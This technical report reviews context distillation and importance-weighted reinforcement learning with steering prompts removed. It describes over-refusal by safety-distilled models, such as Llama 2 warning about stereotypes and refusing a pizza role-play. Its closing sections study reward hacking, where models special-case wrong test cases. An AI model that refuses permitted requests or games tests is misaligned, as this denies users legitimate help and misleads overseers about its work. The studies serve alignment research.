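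Snell and colleagues built their detailed and plainer prompts from the same task input with two templates, a teacher template and a student template. An extractor, f, keeps the final answer and drops any working. Training raises

log π( f(y) | student template(x) ), for y sampled from π₀( · | teacher template(x) ).

In the present procedure, the teacher template adds the steering prompt and the student template leaves x unchanged.

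Snell and colleagues matched the teacher's probabilities for the possible next tokens, because training only on the sampled token discards information and makes the updates noisy. Matching probabilities is less attractive after responses have been selected, because the probabilities also cover other continuations that the steering prompt made likely and no scorer has checked. Training on the selected text alone is noisier but stays closer to what the developer chose.

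Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used prompt removal in *Llama 2* to make Meta's chat models safer. They put a safety preprompt, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", in front of an adversarial prompt and sampled a response. They then fine-tuned the model to give that response to the adversarial prompt without the preprompt. Some preprompts also named the type of risk and laid out the answer point by point, which raised safety scores further.

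On harmless prompts, the method made answers worse and caused more false refusals. When a user asked "Why do people think I like fried chicken?", the model without distillation listed possible reasons, while the distilled model mostly warned against stereotypes. Touvron and colleagues therefore applied the method only to adversarial prompts. Even on those, it could make good answers vague because the model gave too much weight to the preprompt, so they kept a distilled response only if their safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

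That rule checks only safety. In a separate test of how much safety data to use, the model trained on all of it declined to join a role-play about pizza, and its reply scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. The model trained on none of it joined in, and its reply scored 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. A rule based on safety alone would select the refusal. A developer with scores for both objectives can also require that the steered response be at most slightly less helpful than the plain one.

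In *Orca 2*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) used what they call prompt erasure to teach small Microsoft models to reason. A more capable model answered each task under a detailed instruction. They then trained the small models on these answers, replacing the detailed instruction with a generic system message that described a cautious, helpful and harmless assistant. Their new dataset had about 817,000 examples.

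The detailed instructions depended on the type of task. For example, GPT-4 put five shuffled sentences in the right order only when the instruction set out the steps, and failed with three simpler approaches. Tasks of the same type shared an instruction, so the small model could learn which strategy to use from the task itself. Steering prompts for a trade-off pair the same question with every stance. Nothing in the question shows which stance to use, so the developer has to make that choice by selecting among the responses.

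Orca 2 did much better than other models of its size on reasoning tests, but this doesn't show how much prompt erasure contributed, because the models it outperformed also had different training data.

### Letting the policy write and the prompted model grade

Supervised fine-tuning on steered responses trains the policy on text that it would seldom write by itself. The on-policy context distillation of Ye and colleagues avoids this, since the student (the model in training) writes the responses itself. For a response y and a system prompt s that only a frozen teacher sees, training reduces

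(1/|y|) · Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | x, s, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ).

Training raises a token's probability when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it when the teacher assigns it a lower one. This minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), whereas supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(data ‖ student).

Ye and colleagues compared their method with ordinary context distillation, which trains on the teacher's text with the forward KL. The table gives each trained model's percentage accuracy without its system prompt.

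| Model | Medical, ordinary | Medical, on-policy | Safety, ordinary | Safety, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 71.0 | 76.3 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 58.5 | 62.3 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy distillation also did less damage to other abilities than ordinary distillation. When trained with a safety prompt, a small Qwen model scored about 4 points higher on medical questions after on-policy distillation. Freezing the teacher was important, since accuracy on the medical task fell from 56.8% to 50.0% when the teacher shared the student's changing weights.

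These tasks have correct answers, so they provide little evidence about trade-offs. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant. Its baseline, ThinkSafe, resembles the procedure in this report. The model answers harmful questions with an instruction to refuse, a safety classifier filters the responses, and the model then undergoes supervised fine-tuning on the remaining responses without the instruction. In the paper's own method, OPSA, the model answers without any instruction, and a frozen copy of it grades each token. The copy is given an instruction that favours refusal on harmful questions and helpfulness on harmless ones.

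Across five models, OPSA scored 4.00 points higher than ThinkSafe on a combined measure of harmful answers and needless refusals, and 3.04 points higher on reasoning tests. Results for needless refusals varied widely between models. On one set of harmless prompts, the refusal rate fell from 24.4% to 7.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model but rose from 7.6% to 20.8% for the next size up. Part of the difference between the two methods may come from their instructions, because ThinkSafe didn't instruct models to be helpful on harmless questions.

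Fu and colleagues found that the prompted copy and the original model disagreed most within the first 10 tokens of a response to a harmful question. This fits the derivation above, in which the opening words of a response determine its stance. OPSA concentrates its updates on those early tokens, whereas supervised fine-tuning treats all tokens alike. OPSA models resisted attacks better than ThinkSafe models in all five cases when attackers forced an unsafe opening, but did worse in three of the five when an attacker kept rewriting its prompt.

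The quality of the teacher limits the result. In one setup in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), the teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and the student only 10%, so matching the teacher would have made the student refuse more of them. *SafeSteer* (2026), however, reports that a student did not over-refuse after a localised form of distillation, even though its teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that safety instructions also change the teacher's style, which fills the training signal with irrelevant tokens, and that the teacher's guidance breaks down late in a response that began badly.

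*Flux-OPD* (2026) shows that when several steering prompts are used at once, the forward KL draws the student towards the arithmetic mean of the prompted teachers' distributions, while the reverse KL draws it towards their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) derives the same result for teachers with unequal weights. The following probabilities are invented, on the assumption that a response's opening determines its stance.

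| Opening of | "Avoiding harm comes first" | "Being useful comes first" | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-refusal | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Balanced answer | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Very full answer | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

Supervised fine-tuning on both stances would give a balanced answer only 10% of the time, while reverse KL would make the balanced answer the most common one, because the geometric mean favours answers that are reasonably likely under every prompt. However, if the prompts have no good answer in common, the geometric mean may favour text that is merely acceptable under all of them.

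Reverse KL also tends to reduce variety. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) finds that reverse KL gives better average accuracy than forward KL but less diverse answers, and recommends a mix with more weight on forward KL. *PolicyAlign* (2026) chooses reverse KL for safety training because keeping the student away from responses that break the policy rules matters more there than covering every good response.

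On-policy distillation suits a developer who has one steering prompt that already produces the desired trade-off. It needs the teacher's token probabilities but doesn't need a set of scored candidate responses. The developer can't reject responses based on their scores, so the steering prompt alone sets the trade-off.

### Keeping a condition in the training prompt

A developer could also keep something in the prompt that distinguishes the responses. In *Learning Diverse Responses with Prefix-Conditioned Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that several target responses under one prompt interfere with each other, because their updates can point in opposing directions and the model then fits only some of them. If so, a policy trained on all four stances might not even reproduce the mixture, and might instead produce only the stance that is easiest to learn.

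Their remedy is to put "random state:" and a random number before each question as a neutral prefix. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on reasoning problems with 16 responses each. Average accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 53.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 53.9%, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 4.38% in relative terms. The model's answers were also more varied when the prefix was absent.

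Fan and colleagues redraw the number every time an example appears in training, so it gives the model no information about which response to expect. In the derivation above, the ideal policy is then the same mixture for every number, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds. A neutral prefix may help a developer who wants varied answers, but the stance of each answer would still be random.

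Labelling each question with the intended trade-off removes this ambiguity. A very full answer may be a poor default for the ibuprofen question, but it is a correct response to the same question labelled "helpfulness 9, harmlessness 3". Every candidate can then be used as training data. Rewards-in-Context, one of the methods compared in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, uses supervised fine-tuning with such labels. It did well on the reward models used in training, but its results fell sharply when different reward models scored the same responses.

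The paper's own method, which writes preference weights into the prompt and trains with reinforcement learning, did better in that test. Training one policy for all the weights took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate policies with fixed weights. The separate policies averaged about 9.3 hours each, so a developer who needs only one trade-off would save almost no training time by keeping the weights in the prompt.

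If a condition is kept in the prompt during fine-tuning, the policy learns to follow it only if it can't tell from the rest of the input which kind of response to give. Snell and colleagues trained a model to perform one of four tasks according to a number in the prompt. When each number appeared only with inputs from its own task, the model mostly ignored the number. Its accuracy on an input's usual task was 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one. When every number appeared with inputs from all four tasks, accuracy on the usual task was 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one. Preference labels should also appear with all kinds of questions. If cautious labels appear only with medical questions, the policy can learn to be cautious about medicine regardless of the label.

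Removing the steering prompts is better when every user should get the same trade-off and the developer has already chosen it by selecting which responses to train on. Keeping a condition such as "80% harmless" in the prompt makes sense when different products or users need different trade-offs. The condition should then go in the system prompt, where users cannot easily change it to "0% harmless". The training data should also include some examples without a condition, so that the policy has a sensible default. Inoculation prompting keeps an instruction for another reason, to contain an unwanted trait.

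### Checking that the steering prompt is gone

Deleting the text of a steering prompt can still leave traces of it in the training data, or leave a training prompt that differs from the one used in deployment. An empty system field may not be equivalent to a missing one, because some chat templates insert a default system message when the field is missing. Orca 2's results show that even a generic system message affects scores. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 70.88 on DROP, a reading test, with the system message from its training and 57.97 with an empty one. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 85.31 with the message and 92.85 without it. The developer should train with the exact system message that the policy will have when deployed.

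To check the chat template, the developer can tokenize a few training examples and compare everything before the response with what the deployed system would send. This comparison also catches steering text in the user's turn, where a preprompt like Llama 2's may end up. In multi-turn conversations, the assistant's earlier replies may also come from a steered model.

Training code often masks the prompt, which means leaving it out of the loss, as Mitra and colleagues' code did. The masked text is still part of the policy's input, so if it includes a steering prompt, the policy learns to respond to that prompt.

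Models that reason before answering often restate their instructions, for example "The system prompt says avoiding harm comes first, so I should leave out the doses." Training on such reasoning would teach the policy to cite an instruction it has not received. Cutting only that sentence may leave reasoning that no longer supports the answer. Dropping all the reasoning, as Snell and colleagues' extractor does, trains the policy to answer without it, which may be unsuitable if the model is meant to reason when deployed. Discarding the example and sampling again is usually safer.

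Final answers can also refer to the deleted instruction. One of Touvron and colleagues' distilled responses refuses a request because "it goes against my programming rules", although the user's prompt mentions no rules. A developer can search for phrases such as "as instructed", "my guidelines" and "you asked me to be careful", and for any sequence of several words that a response shares with its steering prompt. The developer can find others by comparing word frequencies in steered and plain responses to the same questions. Some of the differences will be legitimate, since a more cautious answer will mention pharmacists more often, so a person should read a sample before deleting anything.

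## Reinforcement learning when the steering prompt is removed

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses for every batch, so the developer has to supply the steering prompts throughout training. Multiplying each update by the importance ratio corrects for removing the prompts after sampling, but it gives very little weight to the unusual responses the prompts were meant to produce.

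### The corrected gradient

Let r(y) be the score of response y, for example a weighted sum of its objective scores. The developer wants to raise the policy's average score under the plain prompt:

J = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(y).

Training moves the weights along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π,

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

This is an average over responses sampled under the plain prompt. Suppose the responses come from π₀(y | x, s) instead, where π₀ is now the policy that wrote the current batch. Multiplying and dividing each term by that probability gives

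When responses are sampled with a steering prompt s but the model is trained without it, each response needs an importance weight to correct for the difference between the two distributions. For a user prompt x, the gradient of the expected reward without the steering prompt is ∇J = Σ_y π₀(y | x, s) · ρ(y) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x), where π₀ is the model that samples the responses, π is the model being trained, r(y) is the reward for response y, and ρ(y) = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x, s) is the importance weight.

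The developer can therefore average over steered samples, as long as each one is multiplied by its importance ratio ρ(y). Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Off-Context GRPO* for prompts that contain extra guidance. The proof requires that the steered policy can produce every rewarded response that the plain policy can. Their sampler cut off unlikely tokens, which can break this condition.

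Other choices of ratio optimise something else.

| Ratio | What the first update does |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt over steering prompt | Raises the average score under the plain prompt |
| No ratio, or plain prompt over plain prompt | Copies high-scoring steered responses, however rare they are under the plain prompt |
| Steering prompt over steering prompt | Raises the average score while the steering prompt is present |

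If the scores are positive and the ratio is left out, the update is supervised fine-tuning with each response weighted by its score. Its target is the supervised mixture described earlier, with the score as the chance of selection. GRPO's advantages can be negative, in which case training can lower log π(y | x) without limit. When Agrawal and colleagues left out the ratio, the gradients grew early in training and the reward eventually collapsed.

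Using the plain prompt in both the numerator and the denominator has the same effect at first, because the ratio is exactly 1 until the weights change. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* that this made training unstable.

Using the steering prompt for both sampling and the training update trains the policy for a prompt that users will never send. In a toy example from Agrawal and colleagues, a policy can choose a shortcut that works only when the prompt contains a hint, or a sound method that works equally often with or without one. Training with the hint present favours the shortcut. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains under the hinted prompt, which avoids a mismatch between the sampling and training prompts but relies on the improvement carrying over to prompts without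 the hint.

What a model learns with a steering prompt may carry over only partly when the prompt is removed. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with the first half of each solution in the prompt. Without the half-solutions, the rate of solving a training question at least once in eight attempts fell by 27.34% for the smaller model and 10.83% for the larger. Some drop is natural, since half a solution makes any question easier.

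### Why a steered response may count for almost nothing

Suppose a very full answer about ibuprofen is 200 tokens long. Its log-probability is −120 under the plain prompt and −110 under the steering prompt that produced it. Its ratio is

e⁻¹²⁰ / e⁻¹¹⁰ = e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000045.

About 22,000 such answers would together carry as much weight as one sample with a ratio of 1, so even a perfect score on one of them would barely change the policy.

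The derivation is correct here. The plain policy almost never gives this answer, so a small proportional increase in its probability barely changes the average score. The corrected update estimates the same gradient that unlimited sampling from the plain policy would give, so steering can make the estimate more precise but can't increase a rare response's contribution to that gradient.

Before the weights change, the ratio of a steered sample has an expected value of exactly 1, because Σ_y π₀(y | x, s) · π₀(y | x) / π₀(y | x, s) = 1. If most ratios are close to zero, a few must be very large. These belong to responses that are much more likely under the plain prompt than under the steering prompt, and one of them can dominate a batch.

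Agrawal and colleagues analyze the case where answers are either right or wrong. If the policy succeeds with probability p under the plain prompt and q under the guided one, the average ratio is p/q for successes and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for failures. With p = 1% and q = 50%, successes get an average weight of 0.02 and failures 1.98. They interpret this as giving less credit for successes that depended on the guidance and a larger penalty for failures that happened despite it. On average, the contributions from successes and failures still add up to the gradient of p, which is usually tiny when p is close to zero.

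### One denominator for several prompts

With K prompts used equally, the developer can treat all the samples as coming from one mixture:

m(y | x) = (1/K) · Σₖ π₀(y | x, sₖ).

The ratio becomes π(y | x) / m(y | x), whichever prompt produced y. The average over the pooled samples is still correct, by the same multiplying and dividing as before.

If the plain prompt is one of the K, the mixture contains the term (1/K) · π₀(y | x). No other term is negative, so

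m(y | x) ≥ π₀(y | x) / K, and therefore π(y | x) / m(y | x) ≤ K · π(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

Before the weights change, π = π₀, so the ratio cannot exceed K. Later updates on the same batch can raise it above K, but only by as much as the policy has changed.

The ten candidates suggested earlier come from five prompts, two from each of the four steering prompts and two from the plain prompt, so K = 5. Suppose a steered response has log-probability −110 under the plain prompt and −120 under its own steering prompt. Its ordinary ratio would be about 22,000, but its mixture ratio is at most 5. The mixture does little for tiny ratios. The very full answer's ratio rises from 0.000045 to at most five times that, or 0.00023. Using the mixture also requires the developer to compute every response's probability under all five prompts.

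Statisticians call this choice the balance heuristic, and *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) describes it as nearly optimal in variance. *REX-RAG* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train models that answer questions with a search engine. When an answer is wrong, the method may insert a short prompt suggesting another line of reasoning and let the model continue. With α exploratory responses for each plain one, the per-token ratio cannot exceed 1 + α.

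The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 38.7% on seven question sets, compared with 33.6% for the best baseline. Before training, the method discards exploratory responses that are too unlikely under the policy without the steering prompt. If the method were used to trade off objectives, this filter would remove many of the responses that differ most from those sampled without the prompt.

### Ratios for tokens and for whole responses

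GRPO normally computes a separate ratio for each token:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, s, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The whole-response ratio is the product of the per-token ratios. If it were spread evenly across the 200-token answer, each token's ratio would be e⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.95. Training with per-token ratios would therefore give the answer almost full weight, while using the whole-response ratio would reduce its weight to nearly zero.

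The per-token version achieves this by correcting less. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) explains that a per-token ratio corrects the choice of the next token but does not correct for the text before it, which the plain policy might not have written. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that multiplying the ratios up to and including the current token removes this bias. For the ibuprofen answer, the product would be e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007 halfway through and 0.000045 at the end.

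The difference matters more if steering mainly changes the opening, as Fu and colleagues found for refusals. If the whole shift falls on the first ten tokens, each of those has a ratio of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and the other 190 have a ratio of 1. Per-token training then gives less weight to starting a very full answer than to continuing one. The policy could get better at continuing such answers but still rarely start them.

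### Clipping

Clipping is meant to stop the policy from moving too far on one batch. For a token with ratio ρ and advantage A, GRPO maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where ε is often 0.2 and the clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Under a single prompt, ρ starts at 1, so clipping acts only after the policy has moved. With steering prompts, it can act before the first update.

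When the ratio is low, the policy learns from steered text only in good responses. For example, the update gives a token with a ratio of 0.37 a weight of 37% if it belongs to a good response, but the token has no effect in a bad response because the clipped term is constant. When the ratio is above 1.2, clipping removes the tokens in good responses and keeps those in bad responses, with no upper limit on their weight.

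Nath and colleagues removed clipping because training with it diverged after about 50 steps. They suggest that clipping inflated the small ratios of guided responses. A better explanation may be that clipped terms give no gradient, so training didn't push against bad low-ratio tokens. Clipping doesn't always cause divergence, since Agrawal and colleagues kept it at ε = 0.2 and their training was stable, though they made only one update per batch.

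Agrawal and colleagues also split the ratio into two factors:

ρₜ = [π(yₜ | x, …) / π₀(yₜ | x, …)] · [π₀(yₜ | x, …) / π₀(yₜ | x, s, …)].

The first factor measures how far the policy has moved, and the second measures the effect of the prompt. A developer could clip only the first and set a separate upper limit on the second. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any limit that takes effect adds bias. Without limits, though, the ratios can make training unstable.

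In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles with two updates per batch. Removing the ratio from the gradient but keeping clipping had almost no effect on stability, while removing clipping made training unstable. The correction may still be needed when a steering prompt is removed, because the removal can move the ratios far from 1 immediately. In their runs, the old and new policies saw the same prompt and were at most a couple of updates apart, so the ratios should have stayed close to 1.

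### Comparing responses from different prompts

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. With exact whole-response ratios, subtracting a fixed baseline b does not change the average update, because the subtracted term, b · ∇Σ_y π(y | x), is zero: the probabilities always sum to 1. Without exact ratios, this term may not be zero, so the choice of baseline can change the direction of training.

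The developer can put all the prompts' responses in one group or give each prompt its own group. In the earlier pilot, with equal weights, the average scores were 6.4 for "avoiding harm comes first" and 7.0 for "being useful counts somewhat more". If these two share a group, their average advantages before scaling are −0.3 and +0.3, so training favours the second stance. In separate groups, training compares answers only within a stance, so both average advantages are zero.

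Le and colleagues use separate groups for hinted and plain responses, as does *Beacon* (2026), a visual reasoning method. This makes sense for hints, because solving a problem with half the solution in view is not comparable to solving it without that help. Nath and colleagues put both kinds of response in one group. For stances, a shared group seems better, because the developer wants to compare the trade-offs. Pareto ranking also needs a shared group to compare responses across prompts.

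### Experiments with hints

The closest experiments use hints to produce some successes on hard problems where every plain response fails, since GRPO learns nothing from equal rewards.

Guide, a method by Nath and colleagues, first samples responses to the plain prompt. It samples again only if all of them fail, this time adding hints that GPT-4o wrote from a reference solution. For each token, it divides the probability under the plain prompt by the probability under the hinted prompt, then rescales this ratio to boost unlikely tokens. Nath and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with Guide and tested it without hints on seven benchmarks. It averaged 51.0% on the first attempt, compared with 49.3% for ordinary GRPO. With 32 billion parameters and a longer context, Guide scored 56.3% and GRPO 52.9%, but a 7-billion-parameter model with the longer context gained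 only 0.3 points.

Using hints on every question lowered the average from 51.0% to 41.0%, well below ordinary GRPO. Using hints only when fewer than 25% of responses without hints succeeded gave 50.5%.

Agrawal and colleagues used only problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts with the plain prompt, which left 595 for their 7-billion-parameter model. As guidance, they gave the model the first 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of a reference solution. The fixed variant chooses the shortest sufficient portion before training and trains on both the plain and guided versions of each problem. The adaptive variant tries the plain prompt at every step and adds guidance only if every attempt fails. Both variants use per-token ratios with clipping. POPE, an earlier method that they reimplemented, keeps the guided prompt for both sampling and training. The table gives average first-attempt accuracy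 on three mathematics benchmarks, without guidance.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 17.6 | 23.5 | 27.8 |
| POPE | 17.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 |
| Off-Context GRPO, adaptive | 18.9 | 24.4 | 30.8 |
| Off-Context GRPO, fixed | 19.4 | 25.2 | 31.7 |

The 7B results are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each. At 7B, the fixed variant and POPE both solved 51.4% of problems when given 16 attempts at each, so the correction improved first attempts but not the range of problems the model could solve.

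The gains cannot come only from the exact correction in the theory. Without the steering prompt, the success rate on these problems is near zero, so whole-response ratios would give successes almost no weight. Per-token ratios keep more of the signal but introduce some bias, which may be part of why the method works.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested written hints, which are more like steering prompts than the partial solutions are. With hints, the fixed variant did about as well as ordinary GRPO, scoring 46.5% to GRPO's 46.1% on one benchmark and 22.0% to GRPO's 22.6% on another. The adaptive variant still did better than GRPO on both, scoring 49.9% and 23.2%.

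In *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained web-search agents using guidance that lists the first few actions of a reference solution. After a complete failure, the method searches for the shortest list that produces a success. It also puts the guided prompt only in the denominator. On WebWalkerQA, a set of web-search questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 39.9%, compared with 12.1% for reinforcement learning without guidance. The score fell to 35.0% without the search for the shortest list, 23.8% when guidance was not limited to cases of failure, and 21.8% without the training objective that combines guided and plain responses.

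Two findings probably carry over to trade-offs: the denominator should use the prompt that produced the response, and the developer should steer no more than necessary. The rule for when to steer needs changing, because plain answers to the ibuprofen question don't fail. Their scores are reasonably good but close together, so a developer could add steering prompts when the plain scores in a group vary too little. The size of the gains may not carry over, because a hint supplies information that leads to a correct answer, whereas a stance often gains on one objective by losing on another. None of these experiments measured two conflicting objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

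### Guide's claim about gradients

Nath and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for Guide. Their first lemma states that for any response y sampled with a hint h,

∇ log π(y | x, h) = ρ(y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

Since ρ(y) is positive, the two gradients would always point in the same direction. They give no proof. Before the weights change, multiplying both sides by π(y | x, h) gives

∇π(y | x, h) = ∇π(y | x).

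The lemma therefore assumes that any small change to the weights alters the response's probability by the same amount under both prompts, which is false in general. For example, suppose a model with two weights, a and b, answers yes or no, and the log-odds of "yes" are a under the plain prompt and a + b with the hint. The gradient for "yes" points along (1, 0) under the plain prompt and (1, 1) with the hint, so the two are 45 degrees apart. If the log-odds with the hint were b − a, the gradients would be 135 degrees apart, and following the hinted gradient to make "yes" more likely with the hint would make it less likely under the plain prompt.

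The corrected gradient derived earlier doesn't need this lemma. It uses ∇ log π(y | x) directly and relies on the ratio only to correct the average over many responses.

According to Guide's main theorem, one small update improves the policy more than an ordinary GRPO update does if hinted responses have a positive advantage on average. The proof leaves out the importance ratio and uses the same response for the plain and hinted terms, so the dot product of their gradients becomes a squared length, which cannot be negative. For two different responses, the dot product can be negative, so a positive average advantage does not guarantee the improvement, and the support for Guide comes from its experiments.

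### How strongly to steer

Stronger steering spreads the responses further but leaves fewer usable updates. Ji and colleagues measured this drawback using off-policy risk, which they calculate by summing the token log-ratios in each response and taking the variance of those sums across responses. Off-policy risk kept rising as they gave the model more of the reference actions.

This variance reduces the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give as precise an estimate. If the summed log-ratios are normally distributed with variance v, their mean must be −v/2 because the ratios average 1. The effective sample size is then about e⁻ᵛ times the actual number of samples.

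| Variance of the log-ratio | Mean log-ratio | Effective samples per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 607 |
| 2 | −1 | 135 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 7 |
| 20 | −10 | 0.000002 |

A prompt whose typical response has a ratio of e⁻¹⁰, like the very full ibuprofen answer, belongs in the last row. With the mixture denominator, the effective sample size is at least 1/K of the total, or 200 per 1,000 samples with five prompts. But 200 of those 1,000 samples are drawn without a steering prompt, so in the worst case the steered samples add nothing.

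Agrawal and colleagues recommend short guidance because they can bound each token's ratio in terms of the guidance's length, assuming that no single guidance token changes the next token's log-probability by much. Small shifts within that bound can still add up over a long response. A short steering prompt can also have a strong effect. For example, "being useful comes first" may change an answer more than a long paragraph that repeats the model's usual policy. The developer should measure the log-ratios in the pilot and choose the mildest prompt that spreads the scores enough.

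If the desired answers still have ratios near zero, corrected reinforcement learning will take too long to make them common. As with preference optimisation, the developer can first run supervised fine-tuning on selected examples, then continue with reinforcement learning under the plain prompt.

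## How a policy picks up traits of the steering prompts

Supervised, preference and reinforcement training all make steered responses more probable under the plain prompt. The developer wants the policy to learn the chosen trade-off, but the policy can also pick up unwanted effects of the steering prompt in three ways. The first is through visible phrases and tone, such as an apology at the start of every selected answer about ibuprofen. The second is through reasoning in which the model may consider the prompted behaviour before giving a final answer that avoids it. The third is through statistical traces that no reader would notice, such as slightly altered odds for each word.

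### Visible phrases and tone

Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to reproduce the selected responses in their proportions, so a phrase that appears in 30% of them should appear in about 30% of the policy's answers to similar questions. Selection can make a phrase more common than it was among the candidates. For example, if a judge gives extra harmlessness points for "please speak to your pharmacist", the phrase might appear in a third of the candidates but two-thirds of the selected responses, and the policy would learn the larger share. RLCD's "Thank you" and "Sorry" spread in much the same way, because the reward model scored them highly.

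A style can also spread to prompts that give no reason for it. In one experiment in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), small models learned from mathematical reasoning in French. As an unwanted side effect, they shifted away from English when answering English prompts. Similarly, a policy trained on guarded answers about medicines might start recommending a pharmacist to people who ask about vitamins in vegetables.

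### Reasoning that considers the prompted behaviour

The clearest evidence about reasoning comes from *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test case was wrong. For example, one test for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by checking for those inputs and returning the wrong answer, and they counted any program that did this as a hack.

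Their experiment follows the steering-prompt procedure closely:

1. They sampled solutions under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests, even if this meant special-casing the wrong ones, or go unrewarded. A language model acting as judge found hacks in 28% of the solutions.
2. They drew ten solutions per problem to find ones without hacks, then filtered out any hacks that remained. This left 146 examples.
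3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

For comparison, they also trained on hack-free examples with the system prompt left in, which they call standard training. They tested the models on new problems of the same kind, with and without the prompt.

Standard training lowered the hack rate. Training without the prompt raised it significantly above the untrained model's, even though the training examples contained no hacks. The resulting rate was nearly as high as after standard training on examples that were all hacks. Training on all-hack examples without the prompt raised the rate most.

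The reasoning before each program suggests an explanation. Of the 146 reasoning traces, about half mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In the smallest-of-three example, the model noticed the wrong test, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote a program that returned the true minimum. Because the system prompt is deleted before training, the model learns to reason this way about an ordinary problem, and the same reasoning may lead to a hack on a new one.

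In a random sample of ten traces, the researchers rated seven as innocent, one as borderline and two as suspicious.

ariana_azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o hacked more than before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hack rates, hacked less. All of them hacked more than they did after standard training. Purely statistical traces should have little effect on a different base model, so the researchers conclude that the visible reasoning accounts for at least part of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where they suspect that statistical traces added to it.

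### Objections to the experiment

Readers of the post asked whether the judge had missed some hacks. The researchers replied that they had checked many of the 146 examples by hand and searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test". They found two or three special-cased programs that the judge had passed, and removed them. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge because the model picked either an honest program or a special-cased one.

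Another reader suspected that the filter had favoured responses that talk about hacking. When a problem is hard to hack, a model told to hack may only talk about doing so while writing a clean solution, which passes the filter. If most of the surviving examples came from such problems, they would contain an unusual amount of this talk. The researchers answered that drawing ten solutions often yields a clean one even when hacks are common. The arithmetic supports this. If each solution to a problem has a 90% chance of being a hack, ten independent attempts still produce at least one clean solution 65% of the time.

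The effect also depends on how often the model hacks before training. The clean programs teach it not to hack, while the reasoning teaches it to consider hacking. A model that already hacks frequently has little to learn from the reasoning and more to learn from the programs, which fits the drop in hacking by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. But developers use steering prompts to get behaviour that the plain policy seldom shows. In that case, the reasoning may have the larger effect, and the policy may pick up the unwanted trait.

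The comparison with standard training is less convincing. A commenter pointed out that standard training keeps the instruction to hack in the prompt. When the examples are all hacks, the model can learn to hack when told to, without becoming more likely to hack otherwise. When the examples are clean, the model learns not to follow the instruction. Both effects make standard training look safer than a neutral control would. A fairer control would use a neutral prompt both to sample honest solutions and to train on them. But the objection does not explain why GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o hacked more after training than before.

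The experiment also did not test training on the programs alone, without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be very valuable, as would rewriting the reasoning. One reader guessed that the rise in hacking would mostly disappear. If selection only halved the share of reasoning traces that mention tests, the researchers expected the effect to shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models, which fits their suspicion that GPT-4o-mini also picks up statistical traces.

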